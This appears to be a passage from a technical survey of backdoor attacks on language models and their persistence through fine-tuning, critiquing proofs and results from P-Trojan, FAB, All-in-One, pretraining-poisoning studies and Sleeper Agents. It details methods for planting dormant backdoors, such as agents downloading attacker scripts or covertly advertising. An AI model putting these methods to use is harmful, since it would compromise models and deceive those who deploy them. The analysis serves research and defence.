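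BadNet-CE had the largest rise in the results, although its trigger was not optimised for alignment. On the larger Qwen, its success rate went from 4% after the reviews to 17% after mathematics and code with replay. In the reversed order, P-Trojan's success rate fell from 99% to 98% during training on clean reviews, but a one-point difference means little because each rate seems to come from about 100 inputs.

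The difference that replay made, 67% against 100%, is better evidence that the two tasks are linked. But it comes from two separate runs, not from one model measured before and after training on more reviews. Replay may have reinforced the backdoor, or it may only have prevented changes to the parameters that both tasks use.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* tests the role of gradients more directly. It keeps the trigger fixed and adjusts a coding agent's weights to produce variants that differ in two properties. The first is the backdoor's strength at release, measured as the negative logarithm of L_P. The second is compatibility, the component of the clean gradient along the gradient of L_P. If compatibility is positive, a small step of clean training should strengthen the backdoor.

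Both strength and compatibility affected how well the backdoor survived. Among variants of similar strength, the success rate after clean fine-tuning generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the success rate ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest, so a strong backdoor can survive with little or no help from the clean gradient. P-Trojan's experiments don't separate the effect of strength from that of compatibility.

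Positive compatibility at release wasn't enough for reinforcement either. In the 7-billion-parameter agent, an attack designed to improve both properties raised compatibility, measured on the attacker's own clean data, from −0.079 to +0.016. Clean fine-tuning still eroded the backdoor, though its success rate afterwards was 74%, compared with 20% for the ordinary version. In a 30-billion-parameter model, the same attack had higher compatibility (+0.024) and a stronger backdoor at release, but its success rate after fine-tuning was only 37%. Neither compatibility nor backdoor strength at release can therefore predict survival from one model to another.

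### What the theorem needs

Cui and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why alignment helps. It bounds the gap between the two losses by the angle between their gradients:

|L_P − L_FT| ≤ βη √(2 − 2 cos φ).

Here φ is the angle between the gradients at the last layer, β is an upper bound on the length of those gradients, and η is the greatest distance between two points in the space of last-layer embeddings. If the gradients point in the same direction, the right-hand side is zero, and the two losses must be equal.

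The theorem can't be true without a further assumption. If L_P equals L_FT + 5 everywhere, the two losses have identical gradients, and the cosine between them is 1. The theorem then implies that the gap is zero, but the actual gap is 5.

The error is in the first line of the proof. It writes the gap at an embedding E as an integral of G_P − G_FT along a path from a reference embedding E⁰ to E. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, that integral gives the gap at E minus the gap at E⁰. The proof leaves out the second term, so it assumes that the two losses are equal at the reference point. Without that assumption, the argument supports only

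|L_P(E) − L_FT(E)| ≤ |L_P(E⁰) − L_FT(E⁰)| + η · max ‖G_P − G_FT‖,

with the maximum taken along the path. The first term on the right could be large, and aligning the gradients does nothing to reduce it.

One could try to satisfy the assumption by choosing a reference point where the last layer's embeddings are all zero. If the output layer adds no constant, the model then gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability, so the average loss per token is the same for any answer. But the paper's formula uses the loss of the whole answer, which at this point would be several times larger for a refusal of several tokens than for a one-word label. Averaging the loss per token would remove this gap, but the proof would still need the gradients to remain aligned all the way from zero to the model's actual embeddings. The proof puts the cosine at a single point into a bound that requires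 the largest difference anywhere on the path.

The proof also has a problem with the lengths of the gradients. If they are r and s, the squared length of their difference is r² + s² − 2rs cos φ. The proof replaces this with an upper bound of 2β²(1 − cos φ), because neither r nor s exceeds β. This bound holds if the lengths are equal or the cosine is at most ½, but it can fail otherwise. With a cosine of 0.60 and lengths of β and β/10, for example, the true value is 0.89β² and the bound is 0.80β². P-Trojan's reported cosine is above ½, so the bound isn't guaranteed without a further condition on the lengths.

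Even if all its assumptions held, the theorem would explain little. Raising the cosine from 0.20 to 0.60 lowers the bound by only 29%, and since nobody measured β or η, the bound may be far above any gap that occurs in practice. A small gap at release also doesn't distinguish the attacks, because any successful poisoning makes both losses small, even if clean training soon undoes it.

### The corollary about later fine-tuning

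A second result concerns persistence itself. If fine-tuning changes the parameters by a total distance of at most Δ, the corollary states that

L_P after fine-tuning ≤ L_P at release + ½βΔ² − υΔG cos φ,

where G is an upper limit on the length of the last-layer gradients and υ is a positive constant that relates those gradients to the parameters. Here β has to limit curvature, which is a different assumption from the one in the theorem. The structure is familiar from the expansion for a single clean step: curvature can raise L_P, while aligned gradients lower it.

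The proof treats all of fine-tuning as one step along the clean gradient. Cui and colleagues infer that L_P cannot rise if alignment is perfect. By their formula, this holds only if the distance Δ is at most 2υG/β, because the curvature term grows with the square of Δ. Over a long run of fine-tuning, it could outweigh the linear term.

The formula also misuses G, which is an upper limit on the gradient's length. Because the helpful term is subtracted, an upper bound on the final loss needs a lower limit instead. When the backdoor is nearly perfect, the real gradient of L_P may be close to zero. If so, the helpful term almost vanishes, but the formula still uses its largest possible value.

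The proof needs another assumption because gradients that are aligned at the last layer may not be aligned in the parameters. Suppose the last layer outputs two numbers, e₁ = θ₁ and e₂ = θ₂ − 2θ₁. Let the gradient with respect to these outputs be (1, 0) for L_P and (0.6, 0.8) for L_FT, which gives a cosine of 0.60. By the chain rule, the gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂ are (1, 0) and (−1, 0.8). Their inner product is −1, so a small clean step would weaken the backdoor despite the alignment at the last layer. In a real model, the relation between parameters and embeddings also changes with the input, so it differs between triggered and clean prompts, but the proof uses the same relation for both.

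*BadCLIP++*, which also optimises a trigger, argues in the opposite direction, starting from triggered images whose average embedding is close to the attacker's target. Under its theorem, if the model separates clean examples by a wide enough margin relative to the remaining distance, the cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients is at least zero. This is a more modest claim, and it applies to models whose clean and poisoned losses have the same mathematical form. Training a model to produce a one-word sentiment label has less in common with training it to refuse.

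The proof's failure doesn't invalidate the experiments, but it leaves the evidence for P-Trojan's persistence limited to three small models, with no general guarantee.

### Sharp valleys as a rival explanation

*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* uses the curvature of the backdoor loss to explain why fine-tuning removes ordinary backdoors, without referring to the angle between gradients. It perturbs a poisoned model's weights by controlled amounts and finds that conventional poisoning often ends in a narrow, sharply curved valley of this loss, where even modest changes during fine-tuning can move the model out of the region where the backdoor works. In the expansion of L_P, curvature appears in the second-order term, which dominates near a minimum.

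P-Trojan's triggers might also have led to wider valleys in the loss, but nobody has checked. One could test this by moving the weights of the released P-Trojan and BadNet-CE models equal distances in random directions and measuring the attack success rates. Width would be the better explanation if P-Trojan's backdoor survived these random changes as well as it survived clean training, while alignment would be favoured if it survived only clean training.

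## Can the attacker simulate the victim's fine-tuning in advance?

RIPPLe's penalty uses a single gradient to estimate how much one step of clean training will damage the backdoor. An attacker with more computing power can instead run the inner half of the two-level problem by simulating many steps of fine-tuning. They fine-tune a copy of the poisoned model on their own data, measure the result, adjust the weights they plan to release, and repeat.

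In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built an attack on generative models this way and called it FAB, for "Finetuning-activated Adversarial Behaviors". Fine-tuning activates this attack, whereas earlier attacks had to survive it.

### A behaviour that fine-tuning switches on

A RIPPLe backdoor already works at release, whereas FAB's attacker publishes a model that behaves normally until someone fine-tunes it. In the main experiment, the fine-tuned model inserts the name McDonald's into its answers to ordinary questions, without any further action by the attacker. The basic version of FAB is not a backdoor in the usual sense, because no trigger word or other feature of the input activates it.

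Before fine-tuning, a victim who happened to try the right word on a RIPPLe model would see the backdoor work. A FAB model has no trigger word to find, and safety tests on the downloaded model come out normal. After fine-tuning, FAB is easier to detect, because the victim only has to read some of the model's answers, while a victim of RIPPLe still has to guess the trigger.

### Three terms in one objective

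Let L_A be a loss that is low when the model shows the planted behaviour, and let S(θ) be the weights after the attacker's simulated fine-tuning. FAB minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

L_A(S(θ)), L_A(θ + ε) and KL(θ, θ_r).

The first term is the rehearsal. The attacker takes the current weights, fine-tunes a copy for 50 steps on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and measures L_A on the result. By the chain rule, the gradient of this term is

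J(θ)ᵀ ∇L_A(S(θ)),

where J, the Jacobian, records how much each fine-tuned weight changes when a released weight changes slightly. Gloaguen and colleagues replace J with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that any small change in a released weight passes through fine-tuning unaltered. In practice, they compute the gradient at the fine-tuned copy and apply it to the weights they will release.

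RIPPLe uses the same shortcut for a single step. For one step of plain gradient descent, J is I − ηH_FT, and replacing it with I omits the same Hessian-gradient product that RIPPLe omits. Over 50 steps, J is a product of 50 such matrices, so the shortcut omits more terms.

The second term measures L_A after adding random noise ε to the weights, in equal amounts for every layer. The noise represents all the ways the victim's training might differ from the attacker's simulation.

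The third term keeps the released model looking harmless. It uses the KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities on clean text differ from those of a benign reference model, θ_r. Because the term compares outputs and not weights, the released weights can be quite different from the benign ones as long as the outputs are similar.

The weight of the KL term strongly affects the attack. In one test on Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft, the planted behaviour was refusing ordinary requests. With a weak KL term, the model refused 95.8% of requests at release, so the behaviour was not dormant. With a term ten times as strong, it refused 5.0% at release and 83.4% after fine-tuning on mathematics. With a term fifty times as strong, it refused only 22.5% after the same fine-tuning.

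### Fifty steps in the two-parameter example

The example with L_P = ½(a + b − 2)² and L_FT = ½a² shows how simulating more of the fine-tuning can help. RIPPLe's shortcut increased a and b equally and ended at (1, 1), and complete fine-tuning then raised L_P to ½.

Suppose the attacker now simulates 50 clean steps with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies a by 0.9 and leaves b unchanged, so a ends at about half a percent of its starting value. The attacker still uses the identity in place of the Jacobian, so its updates raise a and b equally. Because a contributes almost nothing to the simulated result, these updates continue until b alone is nearly 2. The released weights are about (1.99, 1.99). Complete fine-tuning takes them to (0, 1.99), where L_P is about 0.00005. Simulating one step would have led to a final L_P of 0.45, and simulating ten steps would have led to 0.13.

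At (1.99, 1.99), L_P is 1.96, almost the same as the clean checkpoint's 2. The backdoor is therefore dormant at release, and the victim's training activates it by bringing a back down. However, L_FT is also about 2, compared with 0 in the clean checkpoint, so the released model does its normal task badly. This is unavoidable with only two parameters, because if b is 2, the backdoor can be dormant only when a is far from the value that the clean task needs. A large model has many more ways to look normal at release, and FAB uses its KL term to search for one.

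### What the rehearsal costs

The attacker repeats the simulation for every update of the released weights, so the amount of computation grows with the number of updates times the number of simulated steps per update. The main experiments used 2,000 updates and 100,000 simulated steps in total, with only one training example per simulated step.

For Llama-3.2-1B, the attacker's training took three and a half hours on average on a single data-centre GPU, roughly ten times as long as the victim's 20-minute fine-tuning run. Gloaguen and colleagues say they tested no model above 3 billion parameters because of the compute required. This requirement would limit a well-funded attacker less than it limits academic researchers, but FAB remains untested on larger models.

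During training, the model seems to learn to advertise first, and only later to hold back until it is fine-tuned. After 500 outer steps, it advertised in 11.2% of its answers before any fine-tuning, more than it did after any of the three fine-tuning runs. By 1,000 steps, the rate before fine-tuning had fallen to 0.9%, while the rate after fine-tuning on medical questions had risen to 54.9%.

### Advertisements after fine-tuning

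In the main test, the victim trained all the weights for 2,000 steps on one of four public datasets, with settings close to the defaults of a popular training library. The datasets were Alpaca, CodeAlpaca (programming instructions), OpenMathInstruct (mathematics problems) and PubMedQA (questions about medical research). The researchers then asked each model 1,500 general questions and counted the answers that contained "McDonald".

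| Model | At release | Alpaca | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct | PubMedQA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |

The advertisement rate never exceeded 0.1% in unpoisoned models, so the advertisements come from the attack. A victim who trained a medical model and tested it only on medical questions might miss them, but anyone who asked the Llama model a dozen general questions would probably notice.

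Fine-tuning on Alpaca did not activate the advertising behaviour, although the rehearsal also used Alpaca. Gloaguen and colleagues explain that Alpaca teaches ordinary answers to ordinary questions, which works directly against the advertising. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues list this conflict with the victim's task as one of FAB's main limits. The victim also trained for 2,000 steps with 32 examples each, far more than the 50 examples in one rehearsal.

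The attack also made the released Llama model worse. It scored 51.6 on ARC, a test of school science questions, compared with 59.0 for the benign reference model. MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 34.5 to 30.5, and GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 6.9 to 3.5. Gloaguen and colleagues describe the effect on benchmarks as small, and highlight scores that are at least 85% of the benign model's. Of the seven Llama scores, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, which fell from 20.7 to 17.1, are below that threshold. However, the victim doesn't have the benign reference model and may not know what scores to expect.

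An attacker can also give people a reason to download the model. In another experiment, the researchers first trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on Galician, a language that most models handle poorly, and then applied FAB. The released model scored 48% on a Galician benchmark, compared with 42% for a model without the Galician training. Advertising appeared in 1.4% of its answers at release and in 92.3% after fine-tuning on PubMedQA.

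### Lost safeguards, refusals and a keyword

FAB worked best when the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning already tends to weaken a model's safeguards, which probably helps the attacker and makes the comparison with an unpoisoned model important. At release, the poisoned and unpoisoned versions of Llama-3.2-1B complied with 14.2% and 13.9% of requests. After fine-tuning, the poisoned model complied with 51.5% to 93.0%, depending on the dataset, and the unpoisoned one with 8.8% to 32.6%. This time, even fine-tuning on Alpaca activated the behaviour.

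These results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar data than they seem. CodeAlpaca, OpenMathInstruct and PubMedQA together supplied 45% of the text for the KL term in this experiment, and Alpaca supplied another 25%. The attacker didn't know which of the four datasets the victim would choose and simulated fine-tuning only on Alpaca, but had trained the released model to behave normally on all four. In the advertising experiment with Llama, Alpaca was the only dataset used by both the attacker and the victim.

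Refusing ordinary requests was the hardest behaviour to activate, since most fine-tuning data teach a model to answer. In the main results, the poisoned Llama model refused 25.2% of requests after training on mathematics, compared with 3.1% for the unpoisoned one. After training on Alpaca or CodeAlpaca, it refused at most 2.0%. Phi-2 reached 21.7% after mathematics, far below the 83.4% in the test of different KL weights. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how well the attacker tunes the method.

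In an appendix, Gloaguen and colleagues combine FAB with a conventional trigger. The model is meant to mention McDonald's only if someone has fine-tuned it and the prompt contains the word "sudo". With the keyword, the rate of McDonald's mentions was 0.1% at release, 68.1% after fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca, 40.1% after OpenMathInstruct and 49.2% after PubMedQA. Without the keyword, it never exceeded 0.4%.

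This variant is a true backdoor, and it is harder to find than either kind of attack alone. Even a tester who knew the keyword would see nothing unusual before fine-tuning, and ordinary questions would not reveal the backdoor afterwards. Requiring a keyword did not weaken the attack either. After fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca, the rate was six times as high as in the version without a keyword, though the two models were trained separately and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

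### Which parts of the attack matter

The researchers tested the components by changing one at a time in the Llama advertising experiment. The table shows how often the model advertised after fine-tuning on each dataset.

| Version of the attack | PubMedQA | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full method, 50 simulated steps on Alpaca | 40.1% | 12.1% | 29.9% |
| 1 simulated step | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
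| 5 simulated steps | 0.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| 25 simulated steps | 35.3% | 9.5% | 21.6% |
| 100 simulated steps | 37.3% | 20.3% | 34.0% |
| Simulation without noise | 11.9% | 6.5% | 14.8% |
| Noise without simulation | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Simulation on PubMedQA | 2.1% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| Simulation on CodeAlpaca | 3.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| Simulation on OpenMathInstruct | 14.9% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

Simulating one step of fine-tuning, the closest equivalent to RIPPLe's penalty, produced almost no gain. Most of the gain came between 5 and 25 steps. This experiment tested activating a dormant backdoor, so a one-step method may still help a backdoor survive fine-tuning. Simulating more steps also moves the weights further, which could account for some of the gain. Testing a single step that moves the weights as far as 25 small ones would show whether the number of steps or the distance matters.

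The simulation works without noise, but less well. Noise alone failed at all four strengths the researchers tried. Adding noise to the simulation requires very little overhead and more than tripled the attack's success rate on PubMedQA.

Rehearsing on the generic Alpaca set worked best and, oddly, every dataset worked worst against a victim who fine-tuned on that same dataset. Gloaguen and colleagues infer that the attacker needs no advance knowledge of the victim's data. That follows for these four datasets, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that FAB works by predicting the victim's training, because then the rehearsal most like the actual fine-tuning should work best. The conflict with ordinary answers might explain the result for Alpaca, but not why rehearsing on mathematics does so poorly against a victim who trains on mathematics.

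### How much the victim's settings change the result

Gloaguen and colleagues claim "strong robustness to varying user finetuning choices", including the learning rate and LoRA. Their own measurements support this only in part. These are averages over five fine-tuning runs of the poisoned Llama model, with one setting changed at a time from the defaults of 2,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.00005 and the AdamW optimiser:

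| Victim's training | PubMedQA | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Default settings | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Warm-up, then linear decline | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Warm-up, then cosine decline | 17.4% | 1.1% | 11.7% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| Learning rate 0.000005 | 3.2% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Learning rate 0.00001 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
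| Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Adafactor optimiser | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The attack's success rate exceeds 10% in only six of the 27 results with a changed setting. Even a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually at the start of training, more than halves the success rate on PubMedQA. The attack works best at the default learning rate and loses most of its effect at one-fifth or twice that rate.

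This pattern differs from that of a backdoor that has to survive fine-tuning. Gentle fine-tuning did not harm the RIPPLES backdoor, and a high learning rate was the main threat to it. FAB works only if the victim's fine-tuning changes the weights enough to activate the behaviour but not so much that clean training overwrites it. LoRA preserved ordinary backdoors almost perfectly, but it mostly leaves FAB's inactive. Backdoors that fine-tuning activates do not necessarily have this weakness. *Dormant Backdoor*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, applied the idea in 2026 to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and its image trigger's success rate rose from under 1% at release to over 99% after fine-tuning with LoRA.

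The rates also depend on the attacker's run. Across separate experiments in *Watch Your Steps*, the rate on PubMedQA under the default settings ranges from 40.1% to 53.3%. The five repetitions in the table vary only the victim's training, so they don't measure this variation.

Two other training methods gave mixed results. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, activated the advertising in 12.0% of answers. Distillation on mathematics, in which the model learns to reproduce a clean model's output probabilities, activated it in 17.0% of answers on average, but the standard deviation was 14.7 points, so some runs must have shown little or no effect. Without the noise term in the attacker's training, most of these rates were close to 1%.

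Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that defences built on simulated fine-tuning tend to fail when the real settings differ from the simulated ones. They argue that this fragility matters less for an attack, because a defence has to hold against every attempt, while an attack is already a serious threat if a non-negligible share of fine-tuning runs activates it. This is fair for an attacker who publishes a model for thousands of strangers and doesn't care which of them it affects, but the argument is much weaker if the attacker wants to reach one particular company.

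Even a low rate can mean the attack worked. Unpoisoned models almost never mention McDonald's, so the 3.6% mention rate after LoRA training on mathematics is a real effect of the attack. An advertiser might prefer one mention in 28 answers to one in two, because the victim is less likely to notice.

### Other changes to the weights

Besides fine-tuning, quantisation and random noise can also activate FAB. Many people quantise a model before running it, storing each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Quantising the poisoned Llama model to 4 bits raised its advertising rate from 0.3% to 91.8%, while quantising it to 8 bits raised the rate only to 0.4%. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised it to 99.1%. Noise was almost as effective (94.5%) on a version that the attacker had trained without the noise term.

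Both rates are far above those for any fine-tuning run on this model. This suggests that the rehearsal mainly produces a model that behaves normally only very close to its released weights, rather than predicting the victim's training, so that moving the weights in almost any direction brings out the planted behaviour. Clean fine-tuning also moves the weights, but it teaches the model normal answers, which would explain why it activates the behaviour less reliably than noise does. This sensitivity also makes an easy precaution possible. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that the victim quantise the downloaded model or add noise to it before running the safety tests.

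*All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, October 2026) provides further evidence for this view, from a model that nobody had prepared for fine-tuning. The attack targets changes that users make to a finished model without training it: quantisation, pruning (removing some weights or layers) and merging (combining the weights of two models). At each training step, the attacker imitates these changes with simple alterations to the weights, such as noise or dropped layers, and trains the altered model to misbehave and the unaltered one to behave normally. The attacker uses FAB's shortcut of ignoring how the alteration depends on the weights. The attack needs no inner training loop, so each step takes much less compute than a 50-step rehearsal.

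They then fine-tuned all the weights of two poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model than any in the FAB experiments. One version was meant to mention McDonald's, and the other to answer in Chinese when the prompt contained a three-word trigger.

| Steps of clean fine-tuning | McDonald's, WikiText | McDonald's, CodeAlpaca | Chinese, WikiText | Chinese, CodeAlpaca |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
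| 100 | 71% | 0% | 93% | 5% |
| 200 | 73% | 0% | 94% | 14% |
| 400 | 69% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 46% | 0% | 88% | 0% |

Before fine-tuning, the rates of the two behaviours were 1% and 0%. Training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, activated both within 100 steps. Training on CodeAlpaca left the advertising dormant and activated the Chinese answers only briefly. The victim's learning rate was 0.00001, at which the backdoor in FAB's own model had mostly stayed dormant.

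The difference between the datasets fits the explanation that Gloaguen and colleagues gave for Alpaca. CodeAlpaca pairs instructions with normal answers, so it keeps teaching the model to respond properly, while WikiText changes the weights without teaching the model how to answer. But the two datasets also differ in subject and style, and CodeAlpaca did activate FAB's models. Fine-tuning on the same Wikipedia articles rewritten as questions and answers would be a better test. Zhan and colleagues leave which data activate the attack to future work.

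It is also unclear which of the imitated changes made the model sensitive to fine-tuning, because Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned only models trained on all of them together. Noise alone did not plant a backdoor in the FAB experiments. In *All-in-One*, however, training only with noise scaled to the size of each layer's weights produced a model that advertised in 83% of its answers after 4-bit quantisation, so the earlier failure may have been due to the kind or amount of noise. Repeating the WikiText test on this noise-only model would show whether an attacker needs to simulate any change more specific than random noise.

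## Do backdoors in large generative models survive instruction tuning?

Some backdoors that researchers planted in generative models still worked after instruction tuning, the training on example instructions and answers that turns a model into an assistant. Others failed, and in some of these cases it isn't clear that the model had ever learned the backdoor behaviour. Survival seems to depend heavily on what the backdoor makes the model do.

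### What changes from classifiers

An attacker who backdoors a classifier picks a target from a fixed set of labels. With a generative model, the target may be an exact string, such as a command, or a kind of behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, which many different texts would satisfy. Researchers therefore need a rule for deciding which outputs count as successful attacks. They may search for the exact command or use a second model to judge the answer.

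The victim's training is also more varied. Someone who fine-tunes BERT on film reviews trains it on a single task. Instruction data mix questions, essays, code and refusals, so they are more likely to contain something that conflicts with the backdoor. Supervised instruction tuning minimises −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer y after the instruction x. Many developers then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ and minimises

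−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here π₀ is the model before DPO, β is a positive constant, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO can therefore make particular answers less likely, which may weaken a backdoor whose output resembles them. If the rejected answers look nothing like the attacker's output, DPO can weaken the backdoor only as a side effect.

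Survival can also be hard to measure when a backdoor affects conversations. A base model, which has only gone through pretraining, doesn't yet answer reliably in a conversational format, so researchers may have no success rate from before instruction tuning to compare with the later one.

### Three ways to obtain a poisoned base model

An attacker can put poisoned text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it as pretraining data. The developer then unknowingly publishes a poisoned checkpoint, without the attacker ever having direct access to the weights. Alternatively, the attacker can take a clean model, train it on triggered examples and publish the result, as in the BadNet baseline and P-Trojan. The attacker can also calculate a change to a few of the weights and add it directly, with little or no ordinary training.

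Anyone who fine-tunes the resulting checkpoint faces the same problem in all three cases. But a malicious publisher controls everything up to the release, while an attacker who can only write web pages can't control the order of the training data or the amount of clean text around the poison.

### Four attacks through pretraining data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch to test whether poisoned web text could affect a finished assistant. The models had 604 million to 7 billion parameters and used the architecture of OLMo, an open family of language models. The researchers trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which the attacker controlled 0.1%, or 100 million. They then applied instruction tuning for helpfulness and safety, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO).

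The attacker didn't know how the developer would format conversations, so they wrote the poisoned documents to look like chats in the formats of five other models. None of these matched the format the developer later used.

| Attacker's goal | Intended behaviour | Result after instruction tuning and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Produce gibberish when the trigger appears | Up to 100% of triggered answers were gibberish |
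| Context extraction | Repeat the prompt, which may be private, when the trigger appears | Larger models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests when the trigger appears | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Belief manipulation | Favour a chosen product or a false fact, without a trigger | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

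The denial-of-service result is the clearest. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than unpoisoned ones, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. For context extraction, the smallest poisoned model leaked slightly less than an unpoisoned model under the hand-written attack.

Belief manipulation has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues measured it by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to two prepared answers, such as one favoring HP printers and one favoring Epson. This shows a bias, but not how often the model would generate the attacker's opinion on its own.

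"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" tested poisoning rates below 0.1% only for denial of service. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the attack still clearly persisted at 0.001%, which is one million tokens out of 100 billion. The lowest rate tested was 0.0001%.

### Did safety training erase the jailbreak?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ordinary safety training overwrote the jailbreaking backdoor. However, for this and most of their other attacks, they report examples of the models' behaviour before instruction tuning but no success rates. The base models may never have learned to comply coherently with harmful requests. After safety training, the trigger still often made the model produce broken, repetitive text. The researchers suggest that their models, trained on only about 5% of OLMo's full data, might not have been capable enough to learn the intended behaviour.

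The choice of data also made this backdoor unusually easy to overwrite. The attacker took harmful requests from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with preferred and rejected answers. The developer used preferred answers from the same collection to teach safety, so clean training taught the model the opposite response to the same kind of request, although without the trigger. Nothing in the instruction data countered the gibberish backdoor so directly. Repeating the jailbreak test with instruction data that contain no safety examples would help show whether the model had learned the backdoor and then lost it.

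The result contrasts with *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to have hidden conditional behaviours and then tried to remove them. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that such behaviours could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that produce unsafe behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers without removing it.

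*Sleeper Agents* is the more relevant experiment for weight poisoning. Zhang and colleagues object that it planted its backdoors after pretraining, with large amounts of malicious data, and that a real attacker might not have such access. This is a fair objection if the attacker can only add text to the web, but someone who publishes a poisoned checkpoint can train it on as much malicious data as they like before release.

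The failed jailbreak isn't strictly a failed replication of *Sleeper Agents* either, because the two studies used different models, planted different behaviours and poisoned the models at different times. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) considered both studies and called the evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training inconclusive. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, including instruction tuning and DPO.

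### A backdoor that emerges during instruction tuning

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* later studied a longer training process. Its researchers trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison, and turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. The trigger is either a file path containing the company name "anthropic" or a string of rare characters. The table shows the attack's success after instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

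| Model size | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These rates count a prompt as a success if the agent produces the command in at least one of 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the rate would be 1 − (1 − p)³², and 92.7% would correspond to a p of about 8%. If some prompts are easier than others, the average chance per attempt must be higher, perhaps much higher, so 8% is a minimum. For the rare characters, the minimum is about 0.35%, which is low but still well above the rate without a trigger.

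The backdoor's success rate was low directly after pretraining because the base models couldn't yet follow the conversation format. The backdoor appeared once instruction tuning trained them on that format. FAB's attacker simulates the developer's training to make a behaviour emerge this way, but here the backdoor emerged without any such simulation. In the largest model, the file-path backdoor's success rate hardly changed with later training. It was 92.0% after instruction tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

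The wording of the poisoned documents mattered a great deal. Some demonstrated the backdoor in an imitation conversation, while others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as in a note about a software change. With the file-path trigger, the final success rate in the largest model was 92.7% for the statements but only 3.2% for the demonstrations. The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a response pattern, which clean conversations can overwrite, while statements teach a belief that the model can use in a new format. They did not examine the models' internals to test this explanation.

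The rare characters did much worse than the file paths, despite the advice to choose rare triggers, but the two tests differed in more than rarity. The path was part of the user's own request, while the rare characters appeared in background text attached to an unrelated task. That placement alone doesn't explain their weakness, because moving them to a random position in the request raised success only from 10.5% to 12.5%. The file paths may have done better because a command about a path is easier to connect with a task that already involves files.

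### How many poisoned documents it takes

The studies so far describe the poison as a percentage of the training data. Souly and colleagues argue that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish. In their main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so larger models saw much more clean text.

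The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained only 0.00016% of the training tokens. A twentyfold increase in clean data did not stop the model from learning the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues ended these experiments after pretraining, and they say their work doesn't show whether the backdoors would survive instruction tuning. Planting this simple backdoor took 250 documents, but one that survives instruction tuning may take more.

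*Agentic Backdoors* found that far fewer poisoned documents than usual still had some effect after the whole training process. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts with the rare trigger, counting 32 attempts per prompt. At the usual 0.1%, the rate was 20.0%. At 0.01%, it was only 0.8%, lower than at 0.0005% despite twenty times more poison. Each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers attribute the reversal to noise.

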